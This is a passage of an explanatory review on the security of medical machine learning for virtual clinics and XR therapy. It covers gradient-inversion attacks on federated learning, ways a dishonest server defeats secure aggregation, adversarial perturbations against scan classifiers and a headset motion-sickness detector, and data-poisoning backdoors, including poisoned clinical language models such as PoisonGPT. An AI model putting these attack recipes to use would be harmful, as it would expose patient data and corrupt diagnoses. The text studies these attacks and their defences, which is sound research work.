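Suppose several virtual clinics want a shared model that scores hand exercises. The server sends every clinic the current parameters $\theta_t$. Clinic $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ records and returns its new parameters $\theta_{t+1}^k$. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clinics with more records:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_{t+1}^k,$$

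where $n$ is the total number of records. It then sends out the new model and the next round begins.

In the simplest version, FedSGD, each clinic processes its records in one batch and sends back a single gradient. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. In the more common version, FedAvg, each clinic takes many training steps and sends the server only their combined effect.

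Bashir, Victor and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning for the Healthcare Metaverse*, recommend federated learning mainly because records stay at the hospital. They also expect it to shorten delays, since devices can train locally, and to produce models that adapt to individual patients. They say it trains models "without compromising privacy". Letafati and Otoum also recommend it, but acknowledge that someone could still infer sensitive information from the model parameters. They therefore have each clinic add noise to its update.

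### How a gradient reveals a record

Take one neuron in the first layer of a model. It multiplies the patient's readings $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$, giving $z = w \cdot x + b$. By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

The unknown factor $\partial L/\partial z$ appears in both, so dividing one by the other removes it:

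$$x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b}.$$

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 over 80 and the bias gradient is 0.5. The weight gradients are then $0.5 \times 120 = 60$ and $0.5 \times 80 = 40$. The server receives all three gradients and divides 60 and 40 by 0.5 to get 120 and 80, without any other information about the patient. The calculation fails only if the bias gradient is zero, for example because the neuron was inactive for that patient.

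With two patients in the batch, the server recovers a mixture of their records. Suppose the first patient has a blood pressure of 120 over 80 and a bias gradient of 0.5, and the second has a blood pressure of 150 over 90 and a bias gradient of 0.3. The averaged weight gradients are 52.5 and 33.5, and the averaged bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives 131.25 over 83.75, which matches neither patient. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result is always a weighted average of the records that activated the neuron, so an attacker has to find a way to separate those records.

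### Searching for a record that fits

Most attacks on deeper networks work by trial and error. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates the gradient it would produce, and compares this with the gradient the clinic sent. The attacker then adjusts the noise to bring the two closer, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, the search is for

$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\; g\big),$$

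where $g$ is the clinic's gradient, $y$ is the label and $d$ measures the distance between gradients. Attacks on images usually add a preference for smooth pictures.

This search gets harder as the batch grows. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested it on five modern image models, assuming a server that follows the rules but studies what it receives. Even with one image per batch, only one model gave a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image reduced that to noise. They warn that their conclusion does not cover common medical set-ups, whose small networks and low-resolution images resemble the cases in which the attack worked. They also tested only one target image in each setting.

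Extra training steps at the clinic also make images harder to reconstruct. In *On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) attacked batches of eight small photographs and measured how far the reconstructions were from the originals. The error was 0.005 after one step, 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight, and they treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. In their tests, the attack worked only in the early stages of training. The reconstructions also tended to lose details. For example, a reconstructed clock had the right outline but did not show the time.

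Not knowing the labels is less of an obstacle for the server. If the batch holds one record, the bias gradient in the last layer of a standard classifier is negative only for the correct class, so the server can read the label from it. Valadi and colleagues consider recovering labels easy unless the batch contains several records of the same class. In a diagnostic model, the label is the diagnosis, which may be the most sensitive item in the record.

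Long headset recordings are partly protected by their size. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one different batch produces exactly the same gradient. The movement-recognition network that Frizzo and colleagues favoured has 1.4 million parameters, while a batch of 64 thirty-second windows, with 21 numbers per frame and 60 frames a second, contains about 2.4 million numbers. The server could not be certain of recovering that batch exactly, although it could discard candidates containing movements that no human body could perform.

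Regular treatment may weaken that protection. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that combine information from several training rounds, and a patient who attends every week could contribute data to many rounds.

### When the server changes the model

A dishonest server can avoid the search by designing a model that keeps the records apart. In the blood-pressure example, it could give two neurons the same weights but different biases, so that one responds to systolic readings above 110 and the other only to readings above 130. The first neuron's gradients combine data from both patients, while the second's come only from the patient at 150. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves weight gradients of 30 and 20 and a bias gradient of 0.25. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient again gives 120 over 80.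 The server must also set the later layers so that a patient who activates both neurons contributes equally to their gradients.

Diana and colleagues used this idea with 1,000 neurons and adjusted the thresholds from round to round. They recovered all 2,048 records in a clinic-sized batch of census data within 11 rounds, then used one more round to confirm that every record was correct. An attacker might recognize a real photograph at a glance, but needs this confirmation for tables of numbers. When clients took several training steps before replying, the attack still recovered at least a quarter of the records exactly, and more than half in most tests.

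The same study included motion recordings from the phones of 30 people, the closest any of these experiments comes to headset data. The recordings had already been reduced to 561 summary features, and the attack needed at most half as many rounds as an older method to confirm its reconstructions. Cui's scoring model also takes summary features. If clinics trained such a model together, a successful attack would reveal each patient's smoothness and range of motion, but not the original sensor traces.

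Chang and colleagues tested a similar attack on medical scans. They simulated five clients with 400 images each, and every client made five passes over its data before sending its update. The server added two layers to the front of the model, having tuned them on similar scans from public sources. From a single round, it recovered 308 of one client's 400 chest X-rays, and 239 of 400 brain scans in a second experiment. The recovered images were almost identical to the originals. The many local training steps that defeat the search method did not prevent this attack.

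Text can be recovered in the same way. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model on radiology reports and discharge summaries in 32-token passages. The server recovered 31% to 44% of sentences word for word. Increasing the batch from 64 to 256 passages lowered the rate on discharge summaries by only about five percentage points. A vocabulary built for radiology made clinical terms easier to recover, probably because it stores many of them whole instead of in fragments.

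In both medical experiments, the server received each client's update separately and all defences were switched off, so the recovery rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what would happen in practice. Clinics could also catch the tampering. Parampottupadam and colleagues added a layer that made the model 1.4% larger, which a routine size check would reveal, but the main software for federated learning does not require this check. Diana and colleagues changed only the weights, which clinics expect to change every round. Valadi and colleagues cite research showing that clients can detect active attacks from anomalies in the model or its gradients, but a clinic would have to run these tests before sending its update.

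### Split learning

Wu and colleagues reconstructed mammograms from a split-learning network, in which a clinic usually runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. Abuadbba and colleagues found a similar problem with heart signals in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models for Privacy Preserving Training?* (2020). They trained a split network to detect abnormal heartbeats, then compared its intermediate values with the original waveforms by eye and with two statistical measures. The intermediate values could reveal much of the original signal.

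Adding layers on the clinic's side reduced the leak but made the model less accurate, and adding noise lowered accuracy considerably more. Networks for one-dimensional signals tend to have few layers, so the raw signal goes through less processing before it leaves the clinic. The muscle signals from Cui's hand frame and the pulse vibrations from a headset are also one-dimensional, so a small model split between a headset and a server could have the same weakness, though the heart-signal study did not test either kind of signal.

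### Hiding each clinic's update

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the clinics' updates without seeing any of them individually. Each pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Here is an example for a single weight, with small numbers for readability:

| Clinic | True update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
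| A | 60 | +7, +15 | 82 |
| B | 20 | −7, +4 | 17 |
| C | 10 | −15, −4 | −9 |
| Total | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the server can compute the correct total but not clinic A's update of 60. This would have blocked the attack by Chang and colleagues as they ran it, because that attack starts from a single client's update. The total and the finished model remain visible, and the model is still open to membership inference.

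The protection depends on having enough honest participants. If only two clinics take part, either one can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. If five take part, a server that colludes with four of them can recover the fifth's update in the same way.

Two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a federated model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. In March 2023, the Swedish privacy authority, IMY, concluded that combining their models would disclose personal data, because either provider could extract some of the other's data through a "cumbersome" but possible attack. IMY's *English Summary* limits this conclusion to that project. Valadi and colleagues report that the project went no further as a result, although Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated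 learning where the partners assess the risks properly.

A follow-up study, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, found fully homomorphic encryption promising for simple models. This encryption lets a server combine updates without decrypting them. Du and colleagues point out that, like other cryptographic methods, it can add a lot of computing and network traffic.

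A dishonest server can get around secure aggregation without any clinic's help. It could send clinic A a tampered model and send the others a version in which the relevant neurons never switch on. The others would then contribute zero for those neurons, so that part of the total would be A's update alone. Clinics could prevent this by comparing the models they received, but the server could instead send every clinic the same tampered model. In FedSGD, adding the clinics' gradients has much the same effect as putting all their patients in one large batch, and the attack by Diana and colleagues is designed to separate the records in large batches. They did not test it against secure aggregation. If it worked, the server would get records without knowing which clinic they came from.

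*FedCVESA* (2026) lists two attacks by other researchers that work directly on the totals. SRATTA targets secure aggregation, and the Cocktail Party attack uses statistics to separate mixed records, much as software can separate voices recorded in the same room.

### Blockchain and swarm learning

A blockchain is a shared record that many parties hold copies of and nobody can easily alter afterwards. *Metaverse in Healthcare Integrated with Explainable AI and Blockchain* (Ali, Armand and colleagues, 2023) proposes storing images, speech, video and clinical data from virtual consultations on a blockchain, and claims that this ensures the data's privacy. A blockchain mainly protects integrity, since an attacker would struggle to change a record unnoticed. Keeping the record secret requires encryption and control over the keys, with or without a blockchain. Permanence can also work against patients,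 because a clinic could not easily delete a therapy recording if a patient withdrew consent.

Swarm learning uses a blockchain to coordinate training without a permanent central server. In *Swarm Learning-based Secure and Fair Model Sharing for Metaverse Healthcare*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2023) simulated a version of it on two healthcare datasets. Their shared model was more accurate than models that each participant trained alone, and about as accurate as one trained on pooled data. But accuracy does not measure how much patient data could be recovered from the model parameters, which participants still exchange. Without a central server, those parameters may reach other clinics instead, the route that worried IMY.

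Hiding the individual updates may not protect the data in networks with no central server either. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) describes an attack on secure aggregation in these networks. The attacker works out candidates for the individual updates from the totals, then inverts them to recover the data. With a simple text model, the attack could recover a private input exactly. With images, even some of the wrong candidates produced recognisable pictures.

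Speed is another obstacle. Letafati and Otoum cite a blockchain proposal whose designers admit that it delays a model's answers too much to be a general solution for the metaverse. Cui's hand frame adjusts its help during the exercise, which would leave no time for several parties to approve each adjustment, but its model could be trained between sessions despite the delay.

A blockchain could still help clinics detect a dishonest server. If the clinics recorded a digital fingerprint of the agreed model design on the blockchain, each clinic could check the model it received and refuse to train one with extra layers. A file signed by all the clinics would serve the same purpose.

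## Small changes to inputs that alter a medical model's output

Even if clinics trained a shared model without leaking any records, an attacker could later make it fail by altering its inputs, without changing the model itself. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong output. Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first showing that deep neural networks are vulnerable to such inputs. Most experiments on medical models have used scans and photographs, but one group has attacked a health model running in a VR headset.

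### Why tiny changes add up

Take a simple model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that the score then rises by

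$$\Delta = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 4/255 per pixel,

$$\Delta = \tfrac{4}{255} \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \approx 1.6.$$

A change of 4/255 is four steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, too little for most people to notice. But if the model converts its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, moving the score from −0.8 to 0.8 raises its estimated probability of disease from 31% to 69%.

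Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less than a deliberate alteration, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01, random changes of 4/255 up or down would typically move the score by about 0.016, a hundredth as much as the deliberate alteration. A model can therefore work well on a grainy image and still fail on an altered one that looks cleaner.

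Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, which are nonlinear overall, behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly. Their fast gradient sign method uses this near-linearity. It calculates how the model's loss, or error, would respond to a change in each pixel, then shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

### The projected-gradient method

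A single large step can overshoot, because the best direction changes as the image changes. The projected-gradient method takes many small steps instead. Starting from the real image $x$ with its correct label $y$, each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{[x-\epsilon,\,x+\epsilon]}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss, and each pixel moves in that direction by a small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is four brightness steps, $\alpha$ is one step, and a pixel starts at 100. After four upward moves, it reaches 104. A fifth would take it to 105, so the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel moves back down.

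In this version, the attacker accepts any wrong answer. To get a specific wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that answer.

Calculating these changes requires white-box access because it uses the model's internal weights. An attacker with black-box access can train a substitute model and compute the changes on that instead. Changes computed this way often cause errors in the real model too.

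### Scans and photographs

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tried both approaches on three classifiers they had modelled on leading published systems. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in photographs of moles. The researchers ran the projected-gradient method for 20 steps and changed no pixel by more than 0.02, or about five brightness levels.

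| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, white-box attack | Accuracy, black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Moles | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Accuracy could fall below chance because the attack pushed every image towards the wrong answer. The black-box attacker had some knowledge of the target, since the substitute model had the same architecture. That may be realistic in medicine, where most published image models start from one of a few public networks. Medical images are also unusually uniform, so an attacker does not have to allow for changes in lighting or camera angle, as someone trying to fool a self-driving car would.

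The same researchers made a visible patch that worked on any image. It reduced accuracy to below 1% with white-box access and below 10% without it. As a control, they used patches of ordinary images that the model strongly associated with the wrong answer, and accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. They suggest that a dishonest doctor could attach such a patch to a camera lens, which would corrupt the picture before any software could check it. But they only added the patches digitally, and a real lens would blur something so close.

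More recently, Chang and colleagues tested a medical vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. They used 900 question-answer pairs covering MRI, CT and X-ray images. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and used the projected-gradient method to steer the model towards it. They had white-box access to the model and changed each pixel by at most 4/255.

| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Attacker's chosen answer |
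|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 96.3% | 41.7% | 54.3% |
| CT | 72.7% | 32.7% | 59.0% |
| X-ray | 70.0% | 16.7% | 76.3% |

The last two columns together account for 92% to 96% of the answers, so when the attacked model went wrong, it usually gave the answer the attacker wanted. An attacker who can choose the error is more dangerous than one who merely causes confusion. But in the example Chang and colleagues illustrate, the model is asked what type of image it is looking at and answers "MRI" for an X-ray. A radiologist would catch that immediately, but would find it much harder to catch a false answer about a small tumour. The published totals do not separate these two kinds of question.

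Neither experiment involved XR. An attack would most directly reach an immersive platform through a scan that software uses to plan an operation or draw a surgeon's overlay. An attacker could easily get white-box access if the hospital used a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Heart signals, records and wearables

The per-pixel limit does not suit every kind of data. An attacker who applies it to an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, adds small square steps that stand out on the smooth curve. The altered signal must also keep the normal order and timing of the waves in each heartbeat, and the changes must survive the filters that recording devices use against muscle noise and mains hum. Chang and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues that avoided the visible steps by measuring how similar two curves look to a person. The altered recordings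 fooled both the classifiers and experienced cardiologists, partly because the changes lay in the valleys of the curve and doctors concentrate on the peaks.

Nobody is likely to inspect the muscle signals from Cui's hand frame during an exercise, so an attacker would probably have less need to make them look natural.

Someone who raises a single blood-pressure reading in a health record may also have to change the readings around it, and perhaps add a prescription, to keep the record medically consistent over time. Changes to free text are harder to spot because clinical notes are already full of abbreviations and misspellings. Chang and colleagues cite attacks that used plausible typing errors to make models assign the wrong diagnosis codes. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a doctor writes "lumbago"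 instead of "back pain" and "alcohol dependence" instead of "alcohol abuse". The meaning hardly changes, but a model's estimate of the patient's risk of opioid abuse falls from high to low.

Signals from a wearable device arrive live, so an attacker has to keep fooling the model without knowing how the patient will move next. One solution is to compute a universal perturbation in advance. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* explains that this is a fixed pattern that can fool a network when added to any sample. Everyday noise also helps the attacker, since a sensor on someone running over uneven ground produces such variable readings that a wrong activity label looks like an ordinary mistake. Headset data also arrives live and contains everyday noise.

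### Motion-sickness detectors in a headset

Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, altered the readings sent to a motion-sickness detector. Their system rated users' sickness as none, low, medium or high. To relieve symptoms, it blurred parts of the scene at the low level, blurred the picture more generally at the medium level, and narrowed the field of view at the high level. A successful attack could withhold the remedy from someone who felt ill or apply a strong one to someone who felt fine.

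They trained three types of neural network on two public datasets. The first held eye and head movements from 27 people in five VR scenes. The second came from 35 people playing a racing game and a flight game. These are the results for the LSTM, a network designed for sequences, which Kundu and colleagues later used in a headset:

| Attack | Accuracy, VR scenes | Accuracy, games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 93% |
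| Fast gradient sign | 52% | 64% |
| Projected gradient | 28% | 44% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16% | 20% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error. Like the other two attacks, it needed white-box access in these tests. When Kundu and colleagues computed the changes on one network and used them against another, accuracy fell to between 37% and 49% on the VR scenes and to between 48% and 71% on the games data. An attack computed on a substitute model would therefore be weaker but still useful.

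The results from the games dataset are less relevant to a headset because the dataset includes facts such as whether the player wears glasses. An attacker could not change such a fact slightly, as they could a sensor reading.

Kundu and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.26 between the original and altered data, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly. This casts doubt on their description of the changes as mostly imperceptible. The wearer would not notice the changes, because the headset never displays these readings, but a program that checked whether the eye and head movements were plausible might detect them.

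They then tested the attack on 30 volunteers, aged 22 to 38, who rode a virtual roller coaster in an HTC Vive Pro Eye. Each person rode under three conditions, in varying order: with no attack, with an attack, and with an attack plus a program designed to detect it. The attack started after one minute and lasted two minutes. Participants rated their discomfort from 0 to 10 every 30 seconds.

| Condition | Average discomfort |
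|---|---|
| No attack | 1.89 |
| Attack | 4.89 |
| Attack with detector | 1.91 |

The difference between the first two conditions was statistically significant, and one participant left the ride during the attack because he felt so unwell. This evidence is unusually direct because it links a change in a model's input to how a person wearing a headset felt. The result probably applies to other healthy adults in fast-moving scenes. Most therapy scenes are gentler than a roller coaster, so an attacker would have less sickness to exploit. But a patient with poor balance might suffer more from the same error, and the study included no patients.

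The detector used a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to the model's prediction for each sample. Eye movements normally mattered most, but after an attack the emphasis shifted to head movements. A second model learned to recognise this shift, and the system discarded any sample it flagged. In offline tests, the version used with the LSTM was right 87% of the time on the VR-scene data, and the best version for another network reached 90%.

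In a clinic, most of the detector's alarms would probably be false because attacks would be rare. Kundu and colleagues trained and tested it on the same three attacks, and acknowledge that it may miss new ones. Discarding samples is also a weakness, because an attacker who altered every reading could leave the system with no data to act on.

### Would anyone bother?

Criminals usually have easier options than making small changes to a model's input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) discuss the much-studied idea of altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, and note that someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead. They looked for a real product whose attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and did not find a compelling one.

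Samuel Finlayson, who led both medical papers that bear his name, largely agrees about violence. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). He notes in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that people have known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few seem motivated to do it.

He thinks money is the more likely motive. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues estimate medical fraud in the United States at $250 billion a year, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to screen claims. If an insurer pays to remove a mole only when a model classifies it as melanoma, a dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma, without using the model's gradients. The insurer might respond by checking that the photograph belongs to the patient and has not been submitted before. Such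 checks are possible because moles, retinas and X-rays are distinctive. The dermatologist could then slightly alter the patient's own photograph, leaving those distinctive features intact. If the case was already borderline, even an expert reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong.

This answers the objection for fraud only where an insurer relies on a model and also checks for simpler tricks. According to the FAQ, Finlayson had found no insurer using image models to approve claims as of 2019, and his *Science* article with Bowers reported no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care.

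People with a motive to alter a model's input often already have access to it. Doctors handle images before they reach the model, and health workers surveyed by Chang and colleagues considered staff much more able than patients to alter the input. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues imagine an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms the disease, and that adds noise to the images of mild cases so that fewer patients qualify. A drug company could similarly alter the scans taken after treatment in a trial.

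Many of these people would hesitate to forge an image but might be more comfortable rotating it or choosing the most favourable of several. Finlayson counts both as adversarial if the purpose is to influence the model. Home VR therapy could create the same temptation if insurers began to pay according to recorded progress, since a provider could submit only the patient's best sessions.

The objection is stronger for sabotage inside a headset. Kundu and colleagues assume an attacker who has broken into the headset, the cloud server or the connection between them. Someone with that much control could probably switch off the sickness remedy directly, or raise the score in Cui's rehabilitation system without touching the sensor readings. The advantage of altering the readings is that the model runs normally and the log shows a plausible result. An attacker who can reach only the sensor stream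 would have to use this method.

### Defences and their cost in accuracy

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* sorts defences into those that clean or rebuild the data, those that make the model more resistant, and those that add a separate detector, as Kundu and colleagues did.

Adversarial training belongs to the second group. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers to the altered inputs. In its general form, this means looking for parameters $\theta$ that solve

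$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to each input, and the outer part reduces the average loss on the changed inputs. Training is slow because the attack has to be repeated as the model changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, using the fast gradient sign method to generate altered images and giving ordinary and altered images equal weight. This reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary ones. Training with random noise instead left the error rate on altered digits at 86% or more. The model trained on altered images was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered digits it got wrong.

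Defences have worked less well on harder tasks. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues report that general-purpose defences materially reduce accuracy, and Jin and colleagues found the same with their surgical robot.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard model is right on 95% of ordinary scans and none of the altered ones, while a hardened model is right on 92% and 60%. If a fraction $q$ of scans has been altered, the two are equally accurate when

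$$0.95(1-q) = 0.92(1-q) + 0.60q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.048$. The hardened model makes fewer mistakes overall only if someone has tampered with more than about one scan in twenty. Few clinics are likely to face that, although a deliberate error may do more harm than an accidental one.

Input cleaning tries to remove the attacker's changes before the model receives the data, for example by compressing or resizing an image. Chang and colleagues warn that these methods may also erase small features on which a diagnosis depends, and they point to MedRDF, a system that instead takes a majority vote over several predictions. Similarly, a filter that smooths out an attacker's rapid jitter in motion data may also smooth out a patient's tremor, which may be what the therapist wants to measure.

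Checking whether the data is physically possible might be safer than smoothing it. Chang and colleagues note that altering a few anatomical landmarks in an X-ray can break the normal relations between them, and that software could use this to detect an attack. A headset could likewise reject readings in which the patient's forearm changes length.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. The guarantee is easy to work out for the linear model with 10,000 pixels, because no permitted change can move its score by more than about 1.6. If the model diagnoses disease above zero, a score of 2 will stay positive, but a score of 1 could be pushed below zero. The largest possible movement is much harder to calculate in a deep network, and a cautious estimate leaves many correct answers without a guarantee. Finlayson, Kohane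 and colleagues found in 2018 that the methods with guarantees worked only on small datasets or were not accurate enough. Chang and colleagues still think the available defences, including certified ones, cannot remove the problem.

A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was calculated for. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which a person would barely notice, counts as a large change in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A model certified up to 4/255 could therefore still fail if a dermatologist tilted the camera.

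Published results for defences without guarantees may overstate how well the defences work. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 such defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported, often because the original tests used too weak an attack. In a fair test, the attacker knows about the defence and can adapt to it. A fair test of Kundu and colleagues' detector would search for altered readings that fool the sickness model but keep the SHAP pattern normal.

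Hospitals can avoid the loss of accuracy by checking for tampering instead of hardening the model. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues propose that a scanner compute a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, which can then be compared with the image that reaches the model. A headset could do the same for batches of sensor readings, as long as the attacker did not control the headset. The check cannot detect a patch on the lens or a camera angle chosen to mislead the model, because those affect the image before the fingerprint is computed.

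A fingerprint check could also flag changes made by well-meaning staff. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, argues that an attack and a workaround can look identical, since both change an input to get a different output, and the true diagnosis is often uncertain. For example, a therapist who knows that a model mistakes a patient's weak arm for lack of effort might adjust the recorded data to keep the exercise at the right level. The check would flag this as tampering, so a clinic that introduces such checks needs to give therapists an open way to overrule the model.

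## Corrupted training data and planted instructions

If a therapist adjusts recorded data to work around a model and the clinic later trains on those recordings, the adjustments also affect the next version. In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts training data so that the resulting model makes errors. Language models that process patient records carry a related risk, because an attacker can plant instructions in those records without changing the training data.

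### How a few recordings plant a backdoor

Suppose a clinic trains a scoring model like Cui's on 2,000 recordings of hand exercises. An attacker adds 20 more from patients who still struggle. In each one the patient taps thumb and forefinger together three times before starting, and the attacker labels it 0.95, or almost fully recovered. Training then looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j \in \text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j \oplus t), 0.95\big),$$

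where $f_\theta$ gives the score and $x_j \oplus t$ is a recording with the taps added. The model can make both sums small by scoring ordinary recordings correctly and giving a high score whenever the taps appear. The clean recordings do not contradict this rule, because nobody in them makes three taps. If a weak patient later makes the taps, the score goes above 0.8 and the motor withdraws its help.

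The hidden rule is a backdoor, and the taps are its trigger. A provider paid by results could plant a backdoor and teach patients the taps as a warm-up. Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that a tester would have to guess the trigger to find the backdoor, and instead looks for traces of the trigger in the model's weights.

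Other poisoning attacks need no trigger. Random wrong labels make a model worse for everyone, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect. But an attacker could mislabel only the recordings of left-handed patients, so that the model misjudges them and nobody else. The clinic would notice only if it tested left-handed patients separately, and even then it might not suspect an attack. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a poisoned radiology model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups and staff mistake the errors for a familiar health disparity.

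### Where bad data gets in

Letafati and Otoum worry about participants who upload mislabelled or manipulated samples to a virtual clinic's servers. The health workers surveyed by Chang and colleagues thought patients were the least able to tamper with training data, giving them an average feasibility rating of 2.19, compared with 4.78 for health workers, 4.92 for cloud providers and 5.14 for cybercriminals. But the survey asked about healthcare datasets in general, whereas a patient with a headset at home produces the recordings and could add a trigger just by moving.

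The patient would have less control over the labels. Most of Cui's labels were interpolated between clinical assessments, so one false assessment could mislabel the recordings before and after it.

Abtahi and colleagues consider the most feasible attackers to be staff with routine access, such as radiology technicians and research coordinators. In federated learning, a partner clinic can send a poisoned update without showing anyone the data behind it. A clinic can also introduce poisoned data or a tampered model by using a public dataset or a pretrained model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an open-source language model whose weights researchers edited to spread misinformation on chosen subjects. They put it on a public model library to show how easily someone might download it without knowing it had been altered.

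Some of the attacks that Abtahi and colleagues describe are speculative. In one, a group stages fake patient visits so that an AI scribe fills the records with false histories, at a cost of $50,000 to $200,000. They give it a low confidence rating and know of no precedent. They also estimate, without measurements, that clinics would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning.

### What poisoning has done to medical models

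Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1% of a public set of small chest X-rays, or about 47 of 4,708 images. Each poisoned image had a white 3-by-3-pixel square near one corner and a false label. The trained model gave the attacker's answer on 98.9% of new images with the square. Its accuracy on clean images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poisoning, so a standard test would have missed the attack. Poisoning more images might reveal the attack, since accuracy averaged only 75.6% when 10% of the images were poisoned.

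Backdoors also work on clinical text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a 90% success rate against four models that predict deaths in hospital. The models kept their accuracy on clean records.

The experiments closest to the hand-exercise example used wearable motion sensors. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, successfully attacked models that recognise people's activities or gait, with minimal changes to the signals. Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026), in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, needed to poison 10% of the data. That would be 48 of 480 sessions in a trial the size of Cui's, though they call the rate very small. Both attacks targeted classifiers rather than a model that scores recovery.

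The best-known medical study, from January 2025, used misinformation without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical statements into a popular training dataset for language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

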